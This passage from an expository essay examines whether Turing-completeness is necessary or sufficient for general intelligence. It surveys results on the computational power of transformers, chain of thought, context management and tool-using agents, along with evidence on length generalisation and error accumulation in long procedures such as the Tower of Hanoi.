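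The proof assumes that programs are represented as plain numbers. Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg represented programs differently and built a self-interpreter for a language whose programs always halt. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) showed that practically any such language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter under their conditions, and concluded that the field needs a better definition of a self-interpreter.

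Turner thought programmers could do without a halting language that interprets itself, since a somewhat stronger halting language can interpret it, and a still stronger one can interpret that. McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* shows that a halting language can also describe a computation that may never end, provided the description leaves open how to execute the computation. A halting program can perform any single step of a universal Turing machine, because each step always finishes. The language lacks only a way to repeat these steps for as long as it takes to reach an answer.

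Suppose we make a universal machine stop after 10¹⁸ steps, which would take about 32 years at a billion steps a second. The limited machine isn't Turing-complete, but it gives the same answers as the unlimited one on every calculation that finishes within the limit. If the unlimited machine could hold an intelligent conversation this afternoon, so could the limited one. Strict universality is therefore not necessary for any intelligent behaviour we could observe.

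### Universal systems that do nothing intelligent

Universality isn't enough for intelligence either. Rule 110, for example, is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays as it is. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is Turing-complete if the row is endless and someone sets up the right starting pattern, including a repeating background on both sides.

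John Conway's Game of Life is Turing-complete too. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Enthusiasts have built working computers in it. They use "gliders", five-cell patterns that move diagonally across the grid, as signals, and arrange collisions between them to act as logic gates. A random starting grid usually settles into small, scattered patterns, some of which blink.

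These examples show that a system isn't intelligent simply because it is universal. They are consistent with the sufficiency claim, which also requires the right program and adequate resources, but they show how heavily the claim depends on that condition. As the encyclopedia article *Turing completeness* points out, knowing that a system is universal doesn't tell us how hard the program is to write or how long it will take to run.

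### Unlimited computation or programmability

The limited machines above show that Turing-completeness, which Casares informally describes as "full programmability", involves two properties. Unlimited computation means there is no bound on the length of a calculation. Programmability is the ability to take on a new procedure without being rebuilt. A machine can have one without the other, but the human calculator Turing described in 1950 has both, with a book of rules that changes for each new job and an unlimited supply of paper.

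| System | Calculations of unlimited length | New procedures without rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Adding machine with an endless tape | Yes | No |
| Universal Turing machine | Yes | Yes |
| Rule 110 on an endless row | Yes | Yes, through the starting pattern |
| Laptop | No | Yes |
| Universal machine with a step limit | No | Yes |
| Block's table | No | Only those its makers foresaw |

The argument that general intelligence needs a Turing-complete machine starts from the fact that people can learn and carry out new algorithms, which is evidence that they are programmable. Nobody has ever done a calculation of unlimited length, and people have the ability to do so only if we assume, as the argument does, that they have unlimited paper and time. The repetition example doesn't require that ability either, since a laptop can run the short copying program, which is correct even for strings too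 long for the laptop to hold.

The phrase "without being rebuilt" must be applied carefully to brains and neural networks. Wells regards a trained network as a finite automaton, and training as the construction of a new one. By that standard, a child who practises the piano for a year is partly rebuilt. The clearest human case of programmability is a person who reads unfamiliar instructions and follows them straight away.

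In practice, programmability tends to bring universality. If a machine can follow any finite table of simple rules and can read and write a store, it becomes Turing-complete once its store and running time can grow without limit. To prevent this, a designer has to restrict the programs deliberately, as Turner did. Programmability also comes in degrees, and even a washing machine with twelve settings has a little of it. The argument therefore supports a weaker requirement than Turing-completeness, namely that a general intelligence must be able to take on roughly as wide a range of new procedures as people can. Unlike strict universality, this ability can be tested by giving a system instructions that nobody prepared it for.

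## Whether language models and agents are Turing-complete

If universality requires a set of rules and a store that somebody can extend, a language model seems to have both. Its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, act as the rules, and the text it reads and writes acts as the store. Whether the model is Turing-complete with this store depends on how much of the text it can access and what happens to text that no longer fits. The proofs below concern expressive power, meaning what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. They don't establish whether training would find such a setting.

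### One pass through a transformer

A transformer produces one token per pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the computation layer by layer. The model turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then has two steps. In the attention step, every position *i* compares itself with each position *j* up to and including its own, which gives a relevance score s_ij. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and position *i* receives a weighted average of the vectors v_j:

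α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik),  y_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the second step, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to pick the next token.

All positions go through a layer at the same time, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, which is fixed, and doesn't grow with the length of the input.

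Complexity theorists compare this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates where signals flow once from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of some fixed depth made of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, so it can combine contributions from the whole input at once, much as attention does.

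William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single pass through a "log-precision" transformer can't compute anything outside TC⁰. The numbers in such a transformer may gain a few bits each time the input doubles in length. They attribute the limit to parallelism. Transformers are easy to train at massive scale because they do so much of their work in parallel, and any other architecture with that advantage will probably have similar limits.

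Consider the problem of finding the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of swaps, such as "first and third". Each swap acts on the order that the earlier swaps left, so the obvious method takes one step per swap. Complexity theorists generally believe that this problem lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, every transformer that has to answer in a single pass will fail on long enough lists, no matter how many layers it has.

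### What the cost of a pass does and does not limit

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a much broader conclusion from the fact that a pass does a bounded amount of work. Attention compares each of N tokens with the others, and each comparison involves *d* numbers, so a pass takes on the order of N²·*d* operations, however difficult the question is. On their set-up, a small Llama model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token input, whether it was asked to explain renewable energy or solve an equation.

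In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time-hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems need more time than any such limit allows. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" on these problems, and that one agent can't in general check another's answers to them.

Their argument does limit what a model can do in a single pass. But a model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so writing T tokens takes roughly T times the work of one pass or more, and T can grow with the problem. Sikka and Sikka consider this reply for reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, and give two reasons to doubt it. The first is that a single step of the reasoning may need more work than one pass provides. This is true of some ways of dividing up a problem, but a Turing machine's computation always breaks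 down into steps that each need only one look-up in a finite table. The second is that real models can write far too few tokens for many tasks. This is a sound practical point, but it applies to any computer with limited time.

Some of their examples also don't exceed the limit. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications, but the matrices fill at least 20,000 tokens, so N² is 400 million and a single pass already takes more operations than the whole task. Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka specify brute force, which means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. An algorithm that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 needs only about 400 million steps, and an agent that can run programs could use it.

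### Text as a tape

In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate text and reads it back on later passes. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) explains that this gives the model more steps in sequence than a single pass allows. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after every swap, so each pass only has to apply one swap.

A model can use its text in place of a Turing machine's tape, with one complication. A Turing machine overwrites its symbols, whereas a model can only add to what it has written. The solution is to write a log of the machine's steps. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use tokens that each record a new state, a written symbol and a head movement. For the adding machine from the first section, started on 1011, the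 log would be:

| Step | Symbol written | Move | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| 2 | 0 | left | carry |
| 3 | 1 | left | stop |

To produce the third entry, the model needs the symbol under the head. Adding up the moves shows that the head is two cells left of the last digit. No entry has written to that cell yet, so it still holds the 0 from the input. (If several entries had written there, the most recent would count.) The state is "carry", and the rule for "carry" and 0 gives the third entry. Attention looks up the symbol, and the feed-forward network applies the rule.

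How much computational power chain of thought adds to a transformer depends on how many steps it may run. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that if the number of steps can grow polynomially with input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that Turing machines can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, the same method simulates any Turing machine.

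### Proofs in which something grows

The proofs that transformers are Turing-complete go back to *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019; longer version 2021), by Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló. Their proof assumes that the transformer can attend to all the text so far and calculate with numbers of unlimited precision. The second assumption is very generous, because a single number with unlimited digits can store a Turing machine's whole tape. Researchers have since tried to prove the result with weaker assumptions.

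| Proof | Text the model must see | Precision of its numbers | Size of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | All of it | Unlimited | Fixed |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | All of it | Grows with the logarithm of the text's length | Fixed |
| Li and Wang | As much as the simulated machine's memory | Fixed | Fixed |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | As much as the simulated machine's memory | Grows even more slowly | Depth and width grow with the logarithm of the memory |

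*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduced the requirements the most. Its transformers simulate a Post machine, which stores its symbols in a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front and may add one at the rear. A queue can hold the contents of a Turing machine's tape if the symbols keep rotating through it, so Post machines are Turing-complete too.

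A sliding context window behaves like a queue because the oldest token leaves the window each time the model writes a new one. In Li and Wang's construction, the oldest token in the window holds the symbol at the front of the queue, and the newest holds the machine's current state. The transformer needs only one layer and one attention head, which retrieves the symbol from the oldest token. The feed-forward network then looks up the rule for that symbol and state, and the model writes the result as the next token.

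Li and Wang also prove the converse. A Turing machine can simulate their transformer with memory proportional to its window, so the two match exactly:

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

The left side is the class of yes-or-no problems that fixed-size transformers can solve with a window proportional to s(n) on inputs of length *n*. The right side is the class that Turing machines can solve with memory proportional to s(n). The equation holds whenever s(n) is at least *n*, so that the input fits. In earlier proofs, the window had to grow with the running time, which can be far larger than the memory. For example, a solver for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, must track little more than the current position but may need an enormous number of moves.

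The simulation requires a longer text, on the order of *t* × *s* tokens for *t* steps of a machine that uses *s* cells. A million steps on 1,000 cells would take around a billion tokens. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, reduce this number by running the same layers several times before each token. With L repetitions, their model needs about 1/L as many tokens and 1/L as large a window as the comparable simulation without repetition. Its visible chain of thought is therefore a poor guide to how many steps it has computed.

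### One model or a family of models

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of these results do not show that any single transformer is Turing-complete. By definition, they argue, a Turing-complete system must be able to run each program on inputs of every length, but a deployed language model has a fixed context window, fixed weights and fixed numerical precision. A proof that lets the window or the precision grow with the input therefore uses a different model for each length. They argue that such a proof instead establishes how large a model has to be for inputs of a given size.

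A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits with one member per length. Such a family exists for any problem that a Turing machine can solve, but no single circuit in it is universal. A family can even solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can, if the *n*-th circuit has the answer for the *n*-th program built in. The proofs about transformers avoid this by giving an explicit procedure for constructing each model, but the procedure still has to build a new model when the input gets too long.

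Cui and colleagues surveyed more than a dozen papers and found that every proof based on scaling the model assumed a context window of non-constant size. Only two of these proofs, including Li and Wang's, worked with fixed precision.

A defender of the proofs can reply that the context window is part of the storage, so lengthening it is like giving a person more paper. Kolaitis and Sengupta do not count the window's length among a transformer's parameters, because a transformer can in principle process an input of any length, just as a finite automaton can. They call this a useful abstraction and note that real windows have a fixed limit, such as 256,000 tokens.

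Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, show that this reply isn't enough. They assume a single transformer has an unlimited context window and an unlimited chain of thought, but fixed precision. They prove that no such transformer can correctly answer every sum in the series 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on. Transformers commonly encode positions as angles, and rounded angles can take only finitely many values, so the position codes eventually repeat. Very small attention weights also round to zero. Past some length, the model can no longer distinguish all the sums, even though each has a different answer.

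Unlimited precision helps less than one might expect. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token before the last in an input of length *n* changes the output of an L-layer transformer by at most

C · (ln *n*)^(L−1) / *n*

where C is a constant that depends on the model. With two layers, the factor after C is about 0.007 for a thousand tokens and 0.000014 for a million. Softmax spreads attention over more and more tokens, so each one counts for less. But changing one digit of a sum changes the answer, however long the sum is. A fixed transformer therefore cannot keep giving the right answer by any fixed margin of confidence.

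Qiao and colleagues prove that even if no margin is required, training has zero probability of producing a suitable transformer under certain conditions, including a limit on how many different chains of thought the model may use for each input. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision can be Turing-complete without these conditions. A suitable transformer can exist even if training has zero probability of producing it, and Brösamle and Eckstein cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that constructs one, though with an exponential slowdown.

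All this seems to contradict Li and Wang, whose transformer has fixed precision and is Turing-complete. The two results are compatible because they treat positions differently. Li and Wang's model has to find the oldest token in its window, and its position code puts a special mark at exactly that distance. When the window gets longer, someone has to move the mark. Li and Wang give a formula for doing so and point out that nothing else in the model changes. Qiao and colleagues allow no changes at all, and they apply the precision limit to the position code as well. Specifying a distance of a million tokens takes about 20 bits and a billion takes about 30, so the information needed does grow with the window. Li and Wang leave it out of the model's size. (They also use "hardmax" attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score and so avoids the dilution that softmax causes.)

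A Turing machine doesn't have this problem, because it moves one cell at a time. Li and Wang's construction comes close to a set of rules plus a store, since one formula covers every window length, but it still requires an adjustment that nobody makes to a deployed model during a task.

### A universal machine with 2,027 rules

Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model with an external memory can simulate a universal Turing machine, but the system relied on outside programs to interpret the model's output. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini examined how little outside help is enough. They left a released model unchanged and let only the text grow.

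The method is based on Lag systems, which Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols, adds the matching rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. A language model can work the same way if it reads a short window at the front of a long text and a program adds its output to the end. Schuurmans and colleagues admit that this is a peculiar use of a model trained to predict the token directly after its window.

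To imitate a Turing machine, the string has to carry a marker for the position of the head, and the rules have to move it. Take the string A B C\* D, where the asterisk is the marker, and a system that reads two symbols at a time. Three rules move the marker one place to the left:

- If neither symbol has the marker, copy the first symbol to the end.
- If the second symbol has it, copy the first symbol to the end with a marker.
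- If the first symbol has it, copy that symbol to the end without the marker.

| Step | Symbols read | Symbol added | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B | A | B C\* D A |
| 2 | B C\* | B\* | C\* D A B\* |
| 3 | C\* D | C | D A B\* C |

The marker has moved from C to B, and the symbols are still in the same circular order. Moving the marker right is much harder, because the model copies each symbol using only that symbol and its right-hand neighbour. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this by sending signals left around the circle at different speeds until one reaches the right-hand neighbour by going almost all the way round. On a string of 1,000 symbols, simulating one step of a Turing machine takes 2,000 calls to the model if the head moves left, and about 998 million if it moves right.

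If every rule adds exactly one symbol, the string never gets longer. The system's memory is then limited to the length of its input, so it belongs to the middle of the three machine classes from the first section and is not Turing-complete. Some rules must therefore add two symbols to let the string grow when the head reaches its end.

Schuurmans and colleagues applied this construction to a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols, designed by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods. This produced a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, 16 of which add two symbols. They then tested Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 on every rule, making the model deterministic by setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and fixing its random seeds. After some experimentation, they found a single system prompt that worked, made up of copies of the rules. For each rule, they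 gave the model this prompt followed by the two symbols on the rule's left-hand side, and compared its reply with the right-hand side. The model applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

Each call contains only the prompt and two symbols, so these tests cover every situation that can arise in any run. This is a proof by exhaustion, and it is valid if the model always gives the same reply to the same input. That assumption matters because a single move takes hundreds of millions of calls, so even one wrong reply in a million would ruin the computation.

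We also learn little about this particular model from the result. Schuurmans and colleagues describe it as unaided, but an external program has to store the growing string, slide the window and repeat the prompt at every call. An ordinary lookup table with 2,027 entries could replace the model, and the system would be just as universal.

Schuurmans and colleagues conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They call this conjecture "admittedly extreme", and nobody has proved or refuted it. If it is true, universality does not distinguish a capable model from an untrained one.

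### What happens to text that no longer fits

Cui and colleagues think the loop around the model deserves as much study as the model. They describe a deployed system as three fixed parts: a transformer, a rule for choosing the next token from its output, and a context manager that selects the text the transformer receives at each step. If the manager can run arbitrary programs, the system is trivially Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. They therefore study simple managers, which can move, add and remove tokens but do no real computing of their own.

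One common method is for the model to replace the contents of a nearly full window with a short summary and carry on. Everything the system retains of the text it has already processed must then fit into one window. A window of fixed length over a fixed vocabulary has only finitely many possible contents, so the system is no more powerful than a finite automaton. Such a system cannot check, for inputs of arbitrary length, whether two strings are equal, whether one string is the mirror image of another, or whether a sum of binary numbers is correct.

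The automaton is very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of 256,000 tokens has 10^1,280,000 possible contents. The automaton's finite size matters only on tasks that require the system to remember more than a full window can hold. In practice, a summary is likely to cause problems well before that limit by leaving out a detail the model needs later.

Cui and colleagues also analyse the queue method, in which the model reads the front of the text and adds one token at the end. They prove that this method has exactly the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to its input, and that a transformer with a two-token window is enough to achieve it. Together with the two papers by Schuurmans, this result shows how computational power changes with context management when the transformer's size and precision stay fixed.

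| Context management | Computing power |
|---|---|
| Summarise old text | At most a finite automaton |
| Read the front of the text, add one token at the end | A Turing machine with memory proportional to the input |
| Read the front of the text, add one or two tokens at the end | A Turing machine |
| Read from and write to an external memory | A Turing machine |

Brösamle and Eckstein simulate Turing machines using summaries, which is consistent with the first row because their proof uses a larger network and window when the simulated machine needs more memory, and each network handles only the computations that fit. They also show that summaries can help within those bounds. Small models that they trained to summarise as they went reliably solved very hard Sudokus, while models of the same size that kept all their text failed beyond a certain length.

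Cui and colleagues make a strong case that context management determines whether a system built on a fixed model is Turing-complete. Most products combine methods, so their scale should not be read as a product ranking. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, summarise old text, but they can also run programs and save files, which remain intact after the next summary.

### Agents with a memory and simple tools

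Qiao and colleagues prove a positive result for agents to go with their negative result for single transformers. Their agent has a memory, two transformers of fixed precision and four simple tools, and it works in a loop:

1. The first transformer reads the memory and decides what to do next.
2. A tool checks whether the task is finished. If it is, another tool extracts the answer from the memory.
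3. If it isn't, a third tool fetches the part of the memory that the decision concerns.
4. The second transformer carries out one operation on that part.
5. The fourth tool writes the result back to the memory, and the loop starts again.

For every Turing machine, one can construct an agent of this kind that gives the same output on every input for which the machine halts. Each round of the loop performs one step of the machine. The transformers' size depends on how many states and symbols the machine has, not on the length of the input or calculation. A single transformer with two different prompts can fill both roles.

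The tools are the same for every Turing machine, so none of them can contain the program the agent is supposed to run. Each tool also finishes in time proportional to the length of its input, but this is a fairly loose restriction, since a tool this fast could perform a step of a universal machine by itself. In Qiao and colleagues' proof, though, the second transformer applies the machine's rules and the tools only move text around, so the agent resembles the human calculator with a notepad.

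They also tested three fairly small open models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air, on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. They tested each model in two ways. As a single model, it received the whole expression and had to answer in one reply, with as much written reasoning as the reply allowed. As an agent, it chose the next operator, a tool fetched that operator and its two numbers, the model worked out the result, and another tool put the result into the expression. This repeated until one number remained. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback.

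On expressions with 30 operators, the agents were more accurate than the single models by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. The paper breaks down GLM's errors over all 1,300 expressions:

| | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off replies or wrong format | 11 | 90 |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Total errors | 352 | 216 |
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |

Of the agent's mathematical errors, 60 came from choosing the wrong operator and 66 from getting a calculation wrong.

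The experiment by Qiao and colleagues shows that small, separate steps and accurate bookkeeping make long calculations more reliable. They present it as support for their theorems, but it does not test them. Their theorem about single transformers concerns inputs of unlimited length and does not predict a failure at 30 operators. An expression with 30 operators takes up a tiny part of a modern context window, so the single models had plenty of memory for the task.

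The benefit was smaller or absent on short expressions, where the agents sometimes did worse than the single models. An agent calls the model twice for each operator, and a mistake in any call makes the answer wrong. If each call were right 99.5% of the time, all 60 calls for a 30-operator expression would be right only about 74% of the time.

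## From what a model can compute to what it learns and carries out

The proofs that transformers are Turing-complete describe weights that would make a model imitate a Turing machine. In practice, a model gets its weights from training, which starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. Training may never reach the weights the proofs describe. Even a model that fits every example may give wrong answers on new inputs.

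Parity is the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A finite automaton with two states can answer it, and so can a transformer with suitable weights. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on parity, but the models failed to learn it even for strings of eight bits. There are only 256 such strings, and the training set had 65,536 examples. After training, the models got only 49.7% to 59.1% of the training examples right, when guessing gives 50%.

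The likely cause is that parity is very sensitive to its input. A function's sensitivity is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Parity on *n* bits has sensitivity *n*, since every flip changes the answer. The sensitivity of majority, which asks whether most bits are 1s, grows only like √*n*, because a single bit matters only when the count is nearly tied. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that the weights that compute a highly sensitive function are isolated, so small changes to them spoil the result. Training is unlikely to find such weights. The same small transformers learned majority easily.

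Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do in a single pass, using 19 tasks. Predictions that a task would be hard were correct much more often than predictions that it would be easy. Seventeen of the tasks count as easy if the only limit is TC⁰, the circuit class that bounds a single pass, but the small transformers they tested mastered only eight.

### Longer than anything in training

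A model length-generalises if it can solve longer cases than those it trained on. The copying experiment by Jelassi and colleagues tested this ability. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. The researchers trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 41 to 500.

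Some of the models were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one symbol at a time and update a memory of fixed size. The researchers gave others a tape or a stack (a store from which a machine can take only the item it added last). The table shows each design's best percentage accuracy on the longer sequences in four of the tasks, where guessing gives 50%.

| Task | RNN | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
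|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |

In general, a network could perform a task on longer inputs than it was trained on only if it had the right kind of memory, and for some designs no amount of extra training data helped. Theorists had already proved both RNNs and transformers Turing-complete under generous assumptions, but that did not change these results. Delétang and colleagues suspected that transformers failed because the codes for positions beyond the 40th never appeared in training.

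These networks were small and had to answer without writing intermediate text, so their scores are weak evidence about current reasoning models. Delétang and colleagues also note that suitable weights may exist even when training fails to find them.

### Which algorithms carry over

Theorists now predict length generalisation with C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far satisfy some condition and compare these counts. For example, a program can check that the brackets in a text of any length balance and never nest more than four deep. It does this by checking that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 throughout and is 0 at the end.

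*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that, under an idealised training procedure, transformers length-generalise on problems that C-RASP can express, which do not include parity. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that a transformer can represent problems outside C-RASP, but longer inputs then require a larger model or larger weights. If training favours simple solutions, it will produce one that works only for short inputs. In the experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, C-RASP correctly predicted length generalisation or its absence on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory. One of its misses was a simple retrieval task, which transformers learned even though C-RASP cannot look up an item by its content.

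The framework doesn't specify how long the training examples must be. Two programs could agree on every text of up to a million symbols and differ on a longer one. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that there is no general way to calculate a safe training length from the size of the program, even for two-layer transformers.

Their proof turns equations into strings. To encode *x* · *y* = *z* with *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, they use a string like this one, where the capital letters are only markers:

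xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY

The string has three x's, two y's and six z's, so the counts satisfy the equation. A C-RASP program can check the pattern by counting. For any polynomial equation, we can join such strings together to build a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If we could calculate a safe length, we could test the program on every string up to that length. It would accept one of them if the equation had a solution, and otherwise it would behave just like a program that accepts nothing. The test would therefore tell us whether the equation has a solution, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

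The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that any particular task is hard to learn. If a transformer also rounds the numbers inside its attention step to a fixed precision, as real ones do, a safe length can be calculated, but in the worst case this length grows exponentially with the size of the transformer.

In practice, the length of the training examples often matters more than their number or the size of the model. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on sums of 15-digit numbers and could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers carried over to 60-digit numbers. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) give a reason in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. When training strings are barely long enough to distinguish the right rule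 from wrong ones, very few random strings do. If that minimum length is 20 and there are two symbols, their guarantee requires about a million times as many examples at that length as it would with much longer strings.

### Learning to use a chain of thought

Writing a chain of thought gives transformers the expressive power of a Turing machine. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position codes, this gain disappears if the model must also be guaranteed to generalise to inputs longer than those it was trained on. Under these conditions, the chains of thought that C-RASP can express solve only problems in TC⁰, which is also the upper limit for a single pass without a chain of thought.

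One difficulty is finding a cell's latest entry in a log of a Turing machine's steps, like the log in the previous section. Transformers can learn to do this in short logs, but the skill doesn't reliably carry over to longer ones.

Kraus and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each cell its own label, which they call a signpost, and by logging changes of value. Suppose a cell starts at 0, and the log shows two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. The model can work out by counting that the cell now holds 1, without knowing which change came last. They prove that transformers with an unlimited supply of signposts can learn, at least under idealised training, to simulate any Turing machine on inputs longer than those they were trained on. A real model needs only a limited number of signposts because its context window is limited.

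They tested the idea on models with 25 million parameters, trained on cases up to length 30. On parity, models that logged changes still worked at length 60, while models with an ordinary chain of thought failed. In another task, the models tracked the order of five objects, as in the cup problem in the previous section. Signposts alone extended their range to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a log of changes improved the results further. The architecture and training set-up were the same throughout, so the differences came from the layout of the notes.

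### The arithmetic of long procedures

A model that has learned the right algorithm still has to carry it out. Suppose each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes. All *n* steps are then right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a 1,000-step procedure succeeds about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability *s*:

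H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |
| 99.999% | 99% | 69,314 |

LeCun made similar assumptions in 2023, in slides that called language models "doomed" because they write one token at a time. Sinha and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that raising accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% barely changes the score on a test of single steps but lets a model carry out procedures ten times as long.

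### Puzzles, sums and a million moves

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made longer without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks (31 moves). It began to fail at around eight disks (255 moves), and its accuracy on larger puzzles fell to nearly zero. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help.

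Part of this collapse could come from the number of moves, which roughly doubles with each extra disk. A model that got each move right 99.5% of the time would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. But constant accuracy doesn't explain why Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, when it had got past move 100 with ten.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test. At about ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people cross a river by boat under rules about who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the models still got zero for not solving it. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has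 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

Lawsen is right about the impossible puzzles, but Claude also failed a solvable River Crossing puzzle with three pairs and only 11 moves. As Lawsen acknowledges, most models failed at the Tower of Hanoi well before they reached the token limit, which suggests that they ended their answers early. The programs show that the models could reproduce the algorithm, a common textbook exercise. They don't show that a model can carry out the algorithm reliably by itself, though an agent that can run programs wouldn't need to.

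Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The models had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they had to answer directly, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen models trained to reason before answering did not.

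The researchers then named many words at once and looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six steps.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) returns to the Tower of Hanoi and describes a system that solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to the model covers a single move and includes only the overall strategy and the current position of the disks. The system takes a vote among several answers before each move.

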